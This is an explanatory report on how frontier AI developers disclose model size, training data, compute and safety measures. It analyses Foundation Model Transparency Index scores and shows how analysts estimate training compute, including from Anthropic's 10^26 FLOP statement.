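# Technical disclosure about frontier AI models and the effect of safety measures on their capabilities

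## What can be disclosed about a model, and to whom

Technical disclosure is the information a developer releases about how it built an AI model and how well the model performs. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Outsiders can use these models but cannot see how they were built. Researchers, customers and lawmakers therefore ask developers to disclose a model's design and how much computing and what data were used to train it. They also ask what the developer did to make the model safe, and whether those measures made it less capable at other tasks.

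### From raw data to a released model

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Developers start by collecting data to build it. They crawl the web, download public datasets, license text from publishers, keep some of what users type into their products, pay people to write examples, and generate "synthetic" text with other models. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) score developers on 100 indicators of openness and assess each of these methods separately. They ask for the five largest sources by volume for most methods, and for the crawler's name and how a website can opt out for web crawling.

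The developer then removes duplicates and low-quality pages, perhaps filters out dangerous or private material, and decides how heavily to draw on each source. The resulting proportions, called the mixture, can differ considerably from the relative sizes of the sources.

A developer can also disclose a model's architecture, which includes the number and type of the network's layers and how they connect. Nearly all large language models use some form of the transformer, in which each layer relates the pieces of a text to one another. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters, called the active parameters, to process a given piece of text, so both its total and active parameter counts are worth reporting.

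Pretraining is the long first stage of a model's learning. The developer splits the data into tokens (words or parts of words) and trains the model to predict each next token, adjusting its parameters to make the right token more likely. The number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP, is most or all of what people call training compute. The prediction error that remains is the loss. Developers record all these numbers and could publish them quickly, so withholding them is a choice. Kaplan (2026) remarked in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that labs rarely share loss data, while releasing Anthropic's own loss curve a month after OpenAI had released one.

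Pretraining produces a model that continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. In reinforcement learning, one common post-training method, the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more frequent. Safety training is the part of post-training meant to make a model refuse harmful requests or otherwise behave as intended. Some developers also keep a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. A developer can disclose the list of post-training stages, the goal of each, the data and the source of the scores.

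This later stage has become more important. The research group Epoch AI estimates that pretraining accounted for 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Since then, developers have relied far more on synthetic data, training for reasoning, and distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. An account that covers only pretraining now omits much of what makes a model capable.

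Before releasing a model, the developer tests it and often adds filters that block certain inputs or outputs. These filters, safety training and the removal of dangerous training data are all safety interventions, but they act at different stages. The developer reports its tests and safeguards in a system card, also called a model card.

### From model cards to the GPT-4 report

Model cards and their counterpart for data, datasheets, both date from 2018. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern et al., 2018) borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics and test results. It provides questions for a dataset's makers about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, and whether the people in it consented. Datasheets were chiefly for the makers, who would have to think about their choices,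 and for anyone deciding whether to use the data. A secondary hope was that researchers without access to a dataset could reconstruct it from the answers.

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a record of one or two pages for each trained model. They were concerned that commercial systems, including face recognition, failed more often on some groups of people than on others, and that nobody found out until the systems were in use. The card therefore centers on test results broken down by group. It asks for much less about how the model was built, and it made an exception for trade secrets from the start. It has room for the type of model and its training algorithms, but Mitchell and colleagues did not want to force disclosure of "proprietary training techniques", and their template notes that information on training data "may not be possible to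 provide in practice". *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports that the model card paper has more than 2,000 citations and that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, has adopted the cards.

OpenAI disclosed much more than a model card would when it described GPT-3 in 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) gives the parameter count (175 billion), the number of layers (96), the width of the layers and the learning rate, along with the same details for seven smaller versions. It also lists five data sources, with the size of each and its weight in the training mixture. Training ran for 300 billion tokens. Filtered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, held 410 billion tokens and had a weight of 60%, so the model trained on about 180 billion of them, less than half. English Wikipedia held only 3 billion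 tokens, and the model went through it 3.4 times. Brown and colleagues also disclosed that a bug had left some test material in the training data and that retraining would have cost too much.

Three years later, OpenAI had changed its practice. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains many pages of test results, including a simulated bar exam on which GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers, but very little about how the model was built. The report describes GPT-4 as a transformer that was pretrained on public and licensed data, then trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI withheld the model size, hardware, training compute and dataset construction method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". One chart shows that OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss from far smaller training runs, but it plots compute as a multiple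 of GPT-4's, so it does not show the absolute amount.

Competition is a reason to keep details from rivals, and safety is a reason to keep them from anyone who might use them to build something dangerous. Neither is a strong reason to withhold them from a reader who will keep them confidential and won't use them for either purpose. OpenAI partly conceded this in the same passage, where it planned to give further technical details to additional third parties who could advise it on the trade-off between these concerns and transparency. The amount that developers disclose publicly has also changed. For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked developers directly for reports. The 14 that agreed released new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, though average scores have since fallen.

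### Who reads, and in how much detail

The public is the widest audience and includes academics, journalists and authors whose books may be in the training data. Anything published to them also reaches rival developers. Downstream providers are companies that build products on another developer's model, and a contract can bind them to confidentiality. Regulators can have legal powers to demand information and duties to protect it. Outside assessors are specialists whom a developer allows to test a model or examine its safety work.

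Disclosures also vary in detail. A general description names kinds of things, and exact figures give amounts. A disclosure is enough to reproduce the work if a competent team with enough money could follow it and arrive at much the same model. Many disclosures fall between these levels. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. This upper limit is more useful than a general description but less precise than an exact figure.

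Training data is an example of how the level of disclosure and the reader interact. For each combination, the table describes what a disclosure could look like and what the reader could do with it.

| | The public | Downstream providers | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General description** | A few sentences on kinds of data: web pages, licensed text, user conversations. Readers learn that user data went in, but not whose or how much. | The same, plus main languages, subject areas and the date the data ends. A company can spot an obvious mismatch with its product. | Kinds of data and how the developer obtained each. An official can decide what to ask next, but can check nothing. |
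| **Exact figures** | Named sources with token counts and weights. Researchers can compare models, and a publisher may find its own site on the list. | Shares by language and field, and the overlap between training data and tests. A company can predict weak spots and discount inflated scores. | Named sources with amounts, dates and licences, in confidence. An official can compare them with contracts and with what the developer told the public. |
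| **Enough to reproduce** | The data itself, or full instructions and code for rebuilding it. Anyone can study it or retrain on it, competitors included. | The same under a restrictive licence. Few companies need it, since they build on the finished model. | Supervised access to the stored data and the processing code. An official can search for a particular book or a person's records without publishing anything. |

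Real disclosures fit these cells fairly well. OpenAI told the public that the data for its o3 and o4-mini models included material from the open internet, from partners, and from users, human trainers and researchers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of the same index project, quotes that sentence and gives it no point for data acquisition methods. The GPT-3 table belongs one row down. It does not reach the bottom row because two of its five sources, "Books1" and "Books2", are described as little more than collections of books from the internet. OpenAI gave the size of Books2 as 55 billion tokens but did not say which books it contained.

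The bottom row also combines two things that Wan and colleagues measure with separate indicators: whether a third party has direct access to the data, and whether the description would let outsiders replicate it. A regulator with a search terminal has access to the data but no description of how to rebuild it. Even with a perfect description, a researcher may fail to replicate the data, since web pages vanish and licences do not transfer. Under *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a standard aimed at reproducible models, a data card covers the entire preparation of the data, which helps with replication but does not provide access.

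Even exact figures are only the developer's claims. Gebru and colleagues state explicitly that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains. Someone has to check, which is the argument for using outside assessors, who mostly get access to the model rather than just the documents other readers receive. When the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it got the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual guardrails), the raw chain of thought the model writes before answering, and answers to a questionnaire. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed and approved the published text. For GPT-5, OpenAI had given outside testers early checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model saved during training.

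Embedded assessors, who work inside a developer with access close to that of staff, should see more. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in this role. The extent of their access is disputed. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

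Assessors may not be able to publish all the evidence they see. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the assessors could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The public therefore had to trust the assessors' judgement.

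### Why the capability cost of safety belongs on the list

Some facts are suitable for disclosure to everyone because they describe a result and reveal little about how to reproduce it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is an attempt to provide such facts to the public, third parties and governments, including figures on how the company divides its compute. The loss of general capability caused by a safety intervention, which researchers also call the alignment tax or safety tax, seems suitable too. To measure it, a developer runs the same tests on the model and on a comparison model without the intervention.

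A safety claim is hard to interpret without a measure of how the safeguard affects the model's capabilities. Suppose a developer reports that its model refuses 99 of 100 requests for help with a weapon. A model that refused everything would do at least as well, and a model too weak to help anyone would be just as harmless. If the report also shows that the model matches its comparison model in mathematics, coding and medicine, and still answers harmless questions, the reader can rule out both explanations. If it shows a large loss in capability, the reader learns that customers have a reason to prefer a less guarded product and that the developer will feel pressure to loosen the safeguard.

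The same gap weakens companies' arguments against regulation. A company may say that a proposed safeguard would ruin its product, and that may well be true, but legislators can't check because the comparison model usually exists only inside the company. The company can also stress the damage when it opposes a rule and play it down when it sells the product. An outside assessor with access to both versions could settle the question, which can't be done by reading system cards.

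Existing forms of disclosure have no standard place for reporting how much safety measures reduce a model's general ability. Among the 100 indicators of Wan and colleagues, the closest covers whether a developer evaluates and discloses the impact of its post-training mitigations, and none is devoted to their effect on general ability. Developers can also unintentionally obscure this effect by testing different versions of a model for different purposes. The GPT-4 report does this, apart from one comparison of the two versions on exam questions. OpenAI ran the exams on the model after reinforcement learning from human feedback and the standard benchmarks on the model before it. GPT-4's score of 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, therefore comes from a version that had not yet had the training meant to make it behave well.

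## How much developers publish today

The most systematic measure of what developers publish is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton have compiled since 2023. (Foundation models, which include all frontier models, are trained on broad data and can serve many purposes.) In the latest edition, from December 2025, 13 companies averaged 41 points out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. Among the developers of the best-known models, Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35.

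### How the index works

Each of the 100 indicators is a yes-or-no question about what a company has disclosed, mostly about its flagship model. Wan and colleagues divide them into 34 on the inputs to a model (data, compute and training methods), 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on how people use it afterwards. Every indicator has written conditions and an example of a sufficient answer. For instance, a developer must report training compute in FLOP to one significant figure, so "5 × 10²⁵" would earn the point.

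An incomplete answer often earns nothing on the index. To score on the indicator for basic model properties, a company has to disclose all five: the model's input types, output types, components, size and architecture. Anthropic publishes the inputs and outputs of Claude 4 but withholds its size and architecture, so it gets a zero. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the company objected that the indicator should be split up. That seems fair, since a company gets the same zero whether it omits one property or all five. But a company can earn some points by admitting that it doesn't do something, because the index measures disclosure, and a high score therefore doesn't prove good conduct. Anthropic, for example, got a point for acknowledging that it doesn't watermark Claude's text.

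In spring 2025 the team asked 23 companies to report on themselves, and seven did. It wrote the reports for six more that it considered too important to leave out, among them Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. An AI agent helped search for documents. The team did not score the other ten, which included Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. One company that declined said this type of transparency was not appropriate for enterprise-focused firms, though the three highest-scoring companies all sell mainly to other businesses.

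Two team members then independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the other 138 by discussion. Next, the companies could respond, and many argued their case at length. On average, companies clarified or corrected their answers on about 19 indicators, and their scores rose by nearly 10 points.

A company's score therefore depends partly on how much effort it puts into the exercise. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the other six averaged 25. Wan and colleagues tried to separate effort from openness by looking at six indicators where the evidence has to be public anyway, such as whether anyone can download the model. The companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points on these indicators, and the others averaged 3.5. The gap is proportionally much smaller but remains, so the companies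 that didn't take part are probably somewhat more secretive as well as less helpful.

The paper is inconsistent about two companies' totals, giving Anthropic both 43 and 46 points and Meta both 28 and 31. Anthropic's 100 individual scores on the index's website add up to 46, and the published mean of 40.69 is correct only if both companies have the higher total.

### What companies leave out

A company's total score is a poor guide to its technical disclosure. Of Anthropic's 46 points, 26 are for indicators on use, which cover matters such as usage policies and whistleblower protection. Only 3 are for the 34 indicators on inputs, which cover data, compute and training methods. The pattern is weaker at other companies, and the average company earned 17.8 of the 36 points on use and 9.2 of the 34 on inputs.

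Six companies (Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) scored zero on all four indicators about the model itself. Five others described their architecture in enough detail for an outsider to implement it. They are also the only companies whose flagship models have open weights, meaning that anyone can download the parameters. This overlap is expected, because nobody could run the parameters without knowing the architecture.

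Companies disclose even less about training data. They scored an average of 15% on the five indicators for its properties, such as size and the mix of languages and subjects, and eight companies scored zero. Five disclosed the amount of data. The average was 31% for how companies acquired the data. Only IBM named the sources it had licensed, although the press has reported widely on such deals.

Companies averaged 26% on compute, which overstates how much most of them disclosed. Nine named the owner of the computers they trained on, which is easy to disclose and reveals little. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, published the amount of training compute. Judging by Epoch AI's estimates, the developers of the models that probably used the most compute disclose the least about it. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that ten companies published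 nothing about energy, carbon emissions or water.

IBM and Writer were also the only developers to disclose what their models cost. IBM put the total for its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million: $4 million for processing data, $2 million for searching for good training settings, $2 million for the final pretraining run, and $2 million for post-training and related experiments. The final pretraining run accounted for only a fifth of the cost, so disclosing the compute for that run alone would leave out most of what it took to build such a model. Writer's breakdown is very different, with about $6 million for compute and $1.5 million for research and development.

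Test results are much easier to find, though hard to interpret. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability results, but just two released the code and prompts that others would need to reproduce them. No company met the indicator for disclosing overlap between training data and tests, which requires a figure for every capability test a company reports. Without these figures, a reader can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had seen the answer in training. OpenAI disclosed more about this overlap for GPT-3 in 2020 than it does now.

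Eight companies listed the safety measures they apply in post-training, five of them explained which risk each measure addresses, and three (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) reported how well the measures work. To earn the point for reporting how well they work, a company has to publish the results of its risk tests with and without the safeguards, but it does not have to publish how much the safeguards reduce the model's capabilities.

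### Five models compared

The table shows what five developers had disclosed about their flagship models when Wan and colleagues scored them. OpenAI and Google may have published partial descriptions even where they scored zero, since a partial description may not have earned any points.

| Model | Architecture and parameters | Training compute | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude 4** (Anthropic) | Withheld as proprietary | Withheld. Anthropic names Google and Amazon as cloud partners, but not whose computers trained this model | Kinds of sources, the date of the web data (March 2025) and the crawler's name; no size or mix |
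| **o3** (OpenAI) | Too little for a point | Too little for a point | Kinds of sources; no size or mix |
| **Gemini 2.5** (Google) | Too little for a point | Google's own computers; no total | 4 of 12 points on how Google acquired the data; no size or mix |
| **DeepSeek-R1** (DeepSeek) | Parameter count and a detailed architecture | Duration, hardware, its owner and the division of compute between teams; no total | Size; no mix of languages or subjects |
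| **Granite 3.3** (IBM) | Parameter count and a detailed architecture | Total, hardware, duration, energy and water | Size, mix, licensed sources and enough detail to replicate the dataset |

The three American frontier developers are similar in this respect. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 describes the data as a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, third-party material, work by paid contractors, conversations of users who opted in, and text that Anthropic generated itself. It also mentions removing duplicates and using classification to filter the data. The scorers gave no point for this because the word "including" before these methods leaves open whether Anthropic used others. They also found the card's account of training too vague, since it mentions pretraining, human feedback and training on written principles but does not list every stage.

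DeepSeek's profile is almost the reverse of Anthropic's. It disclosed a great deal about its model and its computers, but earned only 2 of the 12 points for how it acquired its data and one of the five on model safeguards, where Anthropic earned four. Which company is more open depends on whether a reader wants to know how a model works or how its developer limits misuse.

These models are now more than a year old. Anthropic has more recently published an upper limit on training compute for most of its 2026 models, but not for its flagship. This limit probably wouldn't raise a developer's score on the index, and neither would the loss curves from Anthropic and OpenAI, since no indicator covers loss.

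Other evidence from 2026 is more limited. According to MediaWell's *Introducing the 2026 AI Index Report*, Stanford's annual survey found that the most capable models are now among the least transparent, though that finding may rest on the same scores. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) describes a review by the nonprofit Partnership on AI, which also covers 13 developers and draws on more than 150 documents. The review covers what happens after release, such as how people use the models and what incidents occur, so it doesn't supply the missing information on architecture and data.

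### Whether transparency has fallen

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues conclude that the progress made in 2024 has been reversed. But the 17-point drop is a bad measure of that reversal, because the companies, the questions and the method of collecting answers all changed between the 2024 and 2025 editions.

About two thirds of the reported decline comes from a change in which companies were scored. The nine companies in both editions saw their average fall by only five or six points, from about 55 to 49. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, and the companies that left had scored better in 2024 than those that stayed.

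The questions also became harder. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were revised, and 9 stayed the same. In 2024 a company could earn a point by describing what its model can do in terms as general as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had deliberately trained for. Changes like this one could easily cause a fall of five or six points.

Participation also fell. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before. Changes in participation affect comparisons between years. In 2023 the researchers relied on information that was already public, and much of the rise in 2024 came from new facts that companies published in their reports. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, considered it likely that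 the index had contributed to the improvement. If so, some of the gains would disappear once companies stopped submitting reports.

None of this explains away the largest individual declines. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and OpenAI from 49 to 35, although both wrote their own reports in both years. IBM and Writer faced the same harder questions and rose by 31 and 16 points. There are also cases where a company used to disclose a specific fact and has stopped:

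- AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gave the size of its training data (1.2 trillion tokens) and its training compute (6 × 10²³ FLOP) in 2024, and neither in 2025.
- OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but disclosed no provider for o3.
- Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 and none for Llama 4.

Some supposed losses are debatable. In 2024 Meta disclosed that it had used 16,000 chips. For Llama 4 it disclosed the type of chip and a total of 7.38 million chip-hours. The index counts the missing number of chips as a step backwards, but chip-hours are a better starting point for estimating training compute.

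The French company Mistral had the steepest fall, from 55 to 18, partly because its business changed. Its 2024 entry was a model with open weights, but its 2025 flagship, Medium 3, is closed. Mistral also did not write its own report, so the index team wrote it.

The trend looks different over a longer period. Six companies have taken part in all three editions, and their scores rose by about 7 points on average between 2023 and 2025. AI21 Labs gained 41 points, Amazon 27, Anthropic 10 and Google 1, while OpenAI lost 13 and Meta 23. OpenAI and Meta, which led this group in 2023, now disclose less than they did, but several of the others disclose more, so the scores don't show an industry-wide decline.

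### Why IBM can disclose nearly everything

IBM earned every point on data, compute and training methods, so a large company can evidently collect and publish this information. A frontier developer might give up more by doing so. The Granite model whose cost IBM disclosed has 8 billion parameters, less than a twentieth of GPT-3's count. Competitors with far larger budgets probably have little to learn from how IBM trained it, so IBM loses little by publishing the details.

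IBM also has more to gain from disclosure. A bank or hospital that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of that model's risks, so it has reason to ask where the data came from. Consumers rarely choose a chatbot for that reason. IBM's advertising contrasts Granite with models "trained on pirated data". Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points on inputs as the rest. But having business customers doesn't by itself make a company open. Amazon belongs to the same group but scored 39 overall and disclosed almost nothing about how it built its model.

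Disclosure carries a legal risk for frontier developers. Several are defending copyright suits, Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion, and a published list of training data sources could help future plaintiffs. Developers also cite competition. Anthropic gave the same sentence about protecting its competitive advantages and intellectual property for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google was more specific and argued, for example, that exact compute figures, combined with other details, would help rivals and attackers work out its methods.

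Anthropic objected to some of the questions for a different reason, doubting that naming its data licensors or counting its early-access customers would reveal anything about how responsibly it develops AI. This is a reasonable criticism of the total score, which gives a list of the largest customers the same weight as the results of risk tests. It is a weaker defense of secrecy about architecture, compute and the contents of the training data, because researchers need that information to interpret a model's test results.

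Wan and colleagues attribute much of the variation to each company's own priorities. Their best evidence is that similar companies disclose different amounts. Writer keeps its weights closed, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, but it disclosed its compute, energy use and costs and scored 72. The big developers Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, however, all scored between 31 and 46, and all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety. The researchers suspect that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. They know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose.

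### Open weights without open data

A researcher who downloads a model's weights can run the model, modify it and study its internals, but the weights do not include a list of the texts used to train it. A developer can therefore release the weights and keep the training data secret, as most developers who release weights do.

In the 2025 index, the five companies with open weights averaged 50 points, and the other eight averaged 35. IBM and AI21 Labs account for that entire lead. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, whose open models are the most influential, averaged 30, less than the closed developers. All three disclosed the size of their training data but earned no other points for the data's properties. Even AI21 Labs, which earned 11 of the 12 points for explaining how it acquired its data, earned none of the five for describing what the data contained.

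Disclosure had not improved by the summer of 2026. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, the company behind the Firefox browser, examined sixteen notable open releases. None came with the account of the training data that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires for an AI system to count as open source. This omission matters more as open models improve. On one ranking of general capability that Mozilla cites, the top four models on September 1, 2026 were closed and the next four were open.

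Full release is possible, at least for developers without shareholders or a commercial lead to protect. According to Mozilla's introduction, a public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, training code and data.

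## Model size, architecture and training compute

The parameter count and architecture of an open-weight model are public. If the developer also publishes the number of training tokens, simple arithmetic gives a good estimate of the training compute.

The total number of parameters determines how much memory a model needs, and so what hardware can run it. The number of active parameters determines how much computation each token takes, which largely sets how fast and how expensive the model is to run. Training compute depends on the number of active parameters and the amount of training text, and of these figures it comes closest to measuring the size of the training run.

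Total and active parameter counts can differ greatly in a mixture-of-experts model. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. In most layers, a small component called the router picks 8 of 256 "experts" (blocks of parameters) for each token. DeepSeek-V3 therefore needs the memory of a very large model but uses roughly as much computation per token as a much smaller one.

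### Six operations per parameter per token

The usual approximation for training compute is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and colleagues popularized the estimate that training takes about 6 operations per active parameter per token in a 2020 OpenAI paper on how loss falls as models grow. The 6 comes from counting multiplications and additions. To process a token, the network multiplies each active parameter by a number from the previous layer and adds the result to a running total, which makes 2 operations. To reduce the error, training then works backward through the layers. For each layer, it calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and on its inputs; the result for the inputs is used to continue the calculation in the layer before. Each of these two calculations takes another 2 operations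 per parameter, for a total of 6. Running a finished model requires only the forward part, so it takes about 2 operations per active parameter per token.

DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The table compares it with GPT-3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which came out five months before DeepSeek-V3.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Training compute by the formula |
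|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

The formula works well for ordinary pretraining, since its estimates are close to the figures OpenAI gave for GPT-3 (3.14 × 10²³ floating-point operations) and Meta gave for Llama (3.8 × 10²⁵). It leaves out the computation that relates tokens to one another, which is minor for short texts but grows with their length.

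DeepSeek-V3 has the most total parameters of the three models, but Llama took more than 11 times as much compute to train. DeepSeek-V3 still matched or beat Llama on most of the tests that DeepSeek published. Developers now use far more training text per parameter than OpenAI did for GPT-3, partly because a smaller model trained for longer can reach the same loss as a larger one and costs less to run.

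Any two of the three figures in the formula can be used to calculate the third. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed 1.2 trillion training tokens and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which implies a model with about 83 billion active parameters. A developer that wants to hide a model's size therefore has to withhold its compute or its token count too. This partly supports Google's objection that an exact compute figure would help rivals work out other details.

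### What the formula leaves out

DeepSeek reported using a total of 2.79 million chip-hours to train V3. Pretraining took 2.66 million of them and post-training only about 5,000, so the formula covers nearly all of the total. But the total excludes DeepSeek's earlier research and experiments. V3 also learned from the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, whose training DeepSeek counted separately.

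Reinforcement learning has become a much larger omission since then. Generating each token of an answer takes 2 operations per active parameter, and training on it takes 6 more. If a model of V3's size generated a trillion tokens of attempted solutions and trained on all of them, it would use about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 9% of V3's pretraining compute. Ten trillion tokens would take 90%. Attempts that the developer discards still take compute to generate, and readers can't infer any of this compute from the number of pretraining tokens.

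With synthetic data, much of the compute goes into running the model that generates it. A model with 400 billion active parameters would use 8 × 10²³ FLOP to generate a trillion tokens, about a quarter of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. Distillation can leave even more compute uncounted. Meta trained Llama 4 Maverick, which has 17 billion active parameters, partly on the output of Behemoth, which has 288 billion. Behemoth used about 17 times as much compute per token as Maverick, and the formula's result for Maverick includes none of it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) excludes distilled models from its analysis of compute and capability for this reason.

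Developers also use compute on test runs and failed runs. According to its cost figures, only a fifth of what IBM spent on its model went to the final pretraining run. Whether to count the rest depends on what a reader wants to know. Discarded runs add nothing to the finished model, but a competitor starting from scratch would probably need some of its own. Teacher models and synthetic data do contribute to the finished model, so a compute figure that omits them can greatly understate what it took to build.

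### Estimating what developers withhold

Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI models and estimates the training compute of those whose developers don't disclose it. If it knows the number of parameters and training tokens, it counts operations as above. Otherwise it can multiply the number of chips by the length of the run, the chip's top speed and the share of that speed that the developer probably achieved. This share, called utilization, is often between 30% and 50%.

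DeepSeek-V3 can be used to check the hardware method because both calculations are possible. Each of its chips can do 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format, so 2.66 million chip-hours at full speed would perform 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The formula gave 3.3 × 10²⁴, which implies a utilization of 35%. Someone who knew only the chip-hours and assumed 40% utilization would have overestimated the compute by about 15%.

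The method was less accurate for Llama 4. Meta reported 7.38 million chip-hours for two models, Maverick and the smaller Scout. At 40% utilization, that implies 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the published parameter and token counts imply 6.3 × 10²⁴ for the two models together. The hardware estimate is therefore about two thirds too high, even with exact chip-hours. Outsiders usually also have to guess the number of chips and the length of the run from news reports or satellite images of data centers.

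Analysts can also estimate a model's active parameter count from its price and speed. They subtract a guessed profit margin from the price per token, work out how much chip time the remainder would buy, and combine that with a guess at utilization to estimate the count. Speed sets a rough upper limit, because chips have to read the active parameters from memory as they generate each token, and a very large model can't do that quickly on given hardware.

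Estimating training compute from model size then requires a guess at the number of training tokens. Analysts often assume a fixed number of tokens per parameter, so a larger model also trains on more text, and compute grows with the square of the size. Under this assumption, a model half as large as the analyst believes took a quarter of the estimated compute.

Epoch AI labels its compute estimates by how certain it is of them. It gives a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of 3 of a "confident" estimate, a factor of 10 of a "likely" one and a factor of about 30 of a "speculative" one. A likely estimate of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore has a 90% range of 10²⁵ to 10²⁷, which is too wide to tell whether a model crosses a legal threshold. For some closed models, Epoch AI has had to infer compute by comparing their test scores with those of models whose compute it knows. These estimates can't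 be used to study how compute relates to capability, because they are already based on an assumed relationship between the two.

### Claude models below 10²⁶

In December 2026, Anthropic gave an upper limit of 10²⁶ FLOP for the training compute of most of that year's Claude models, which let outsiders check their estimates. Kaplan wrote that the limit holds even for some models that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. According to IT之家, Sam McCandlish acknowledged that disclosing this put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage but thought the issue had become too important for secrecy. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic clarified that the figure includes post-training. A limit on pretraining alone could have left a great deal of reinforcement learning uncounted. It is unclear whether Anthropic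 also counts the compute of any teacher models.

Vladimir Nesov, who replied in the same thread, was one of the estimators whose numbers turned out too high. Nesov had guessed about 3 × 10²⁶ for the Opus 4 series, Anthropic's large models of late 2025 and early 2026, assuming 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter. The formula gives 3.0 × 10²⁶ for those numbers. After Anthropic's statement, Nesov revised the guess to 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 7.3 × 10²⁵, about a quarter of the earlier figure. Halving the tokens per parameter halves the estimate, and the smaller size roughly halves it again because it also reduces the total number of training tokens.

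To make the smaller model fit the price Anthropic charges, Nesov also had to assume that Anthropic's chips run at about 40% utilization rather than 60–70%. Nesov changed the assumed number format too, from 8-bit to 16-bit, in which many chips do half as many operations a second. The estimate in FLOP therefore fell by three quarters, while the estimate of the hardware only halved, from the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 25,000. A FLOP figure without the number format leaves some doubt about how much hardware a run took.

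An error of a factor of four is well within the range Epoch AI allows for a likely estimate. The errors are worrying because most of them were overestimates. When researchers draw a trend through many models, random errors largely cancel, but a shared overestimate shifts the whole trend. Estimators who assume last year's efficiency will keep overestimating as long as training gets more efficient.

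Anthropic's statement applies only to "most" models, though, and Nesov thinks the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10²⁶, as Opus 5.5 probably did. Anthropic also gave no exact figures, so outsiders can't verify the statement, and the company wants to be seen as efficient. On the other hand, Anthropic used the statement to argue for a lower legal threshold, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. It would have had little reason to do that if it only wanted to escape regulation.

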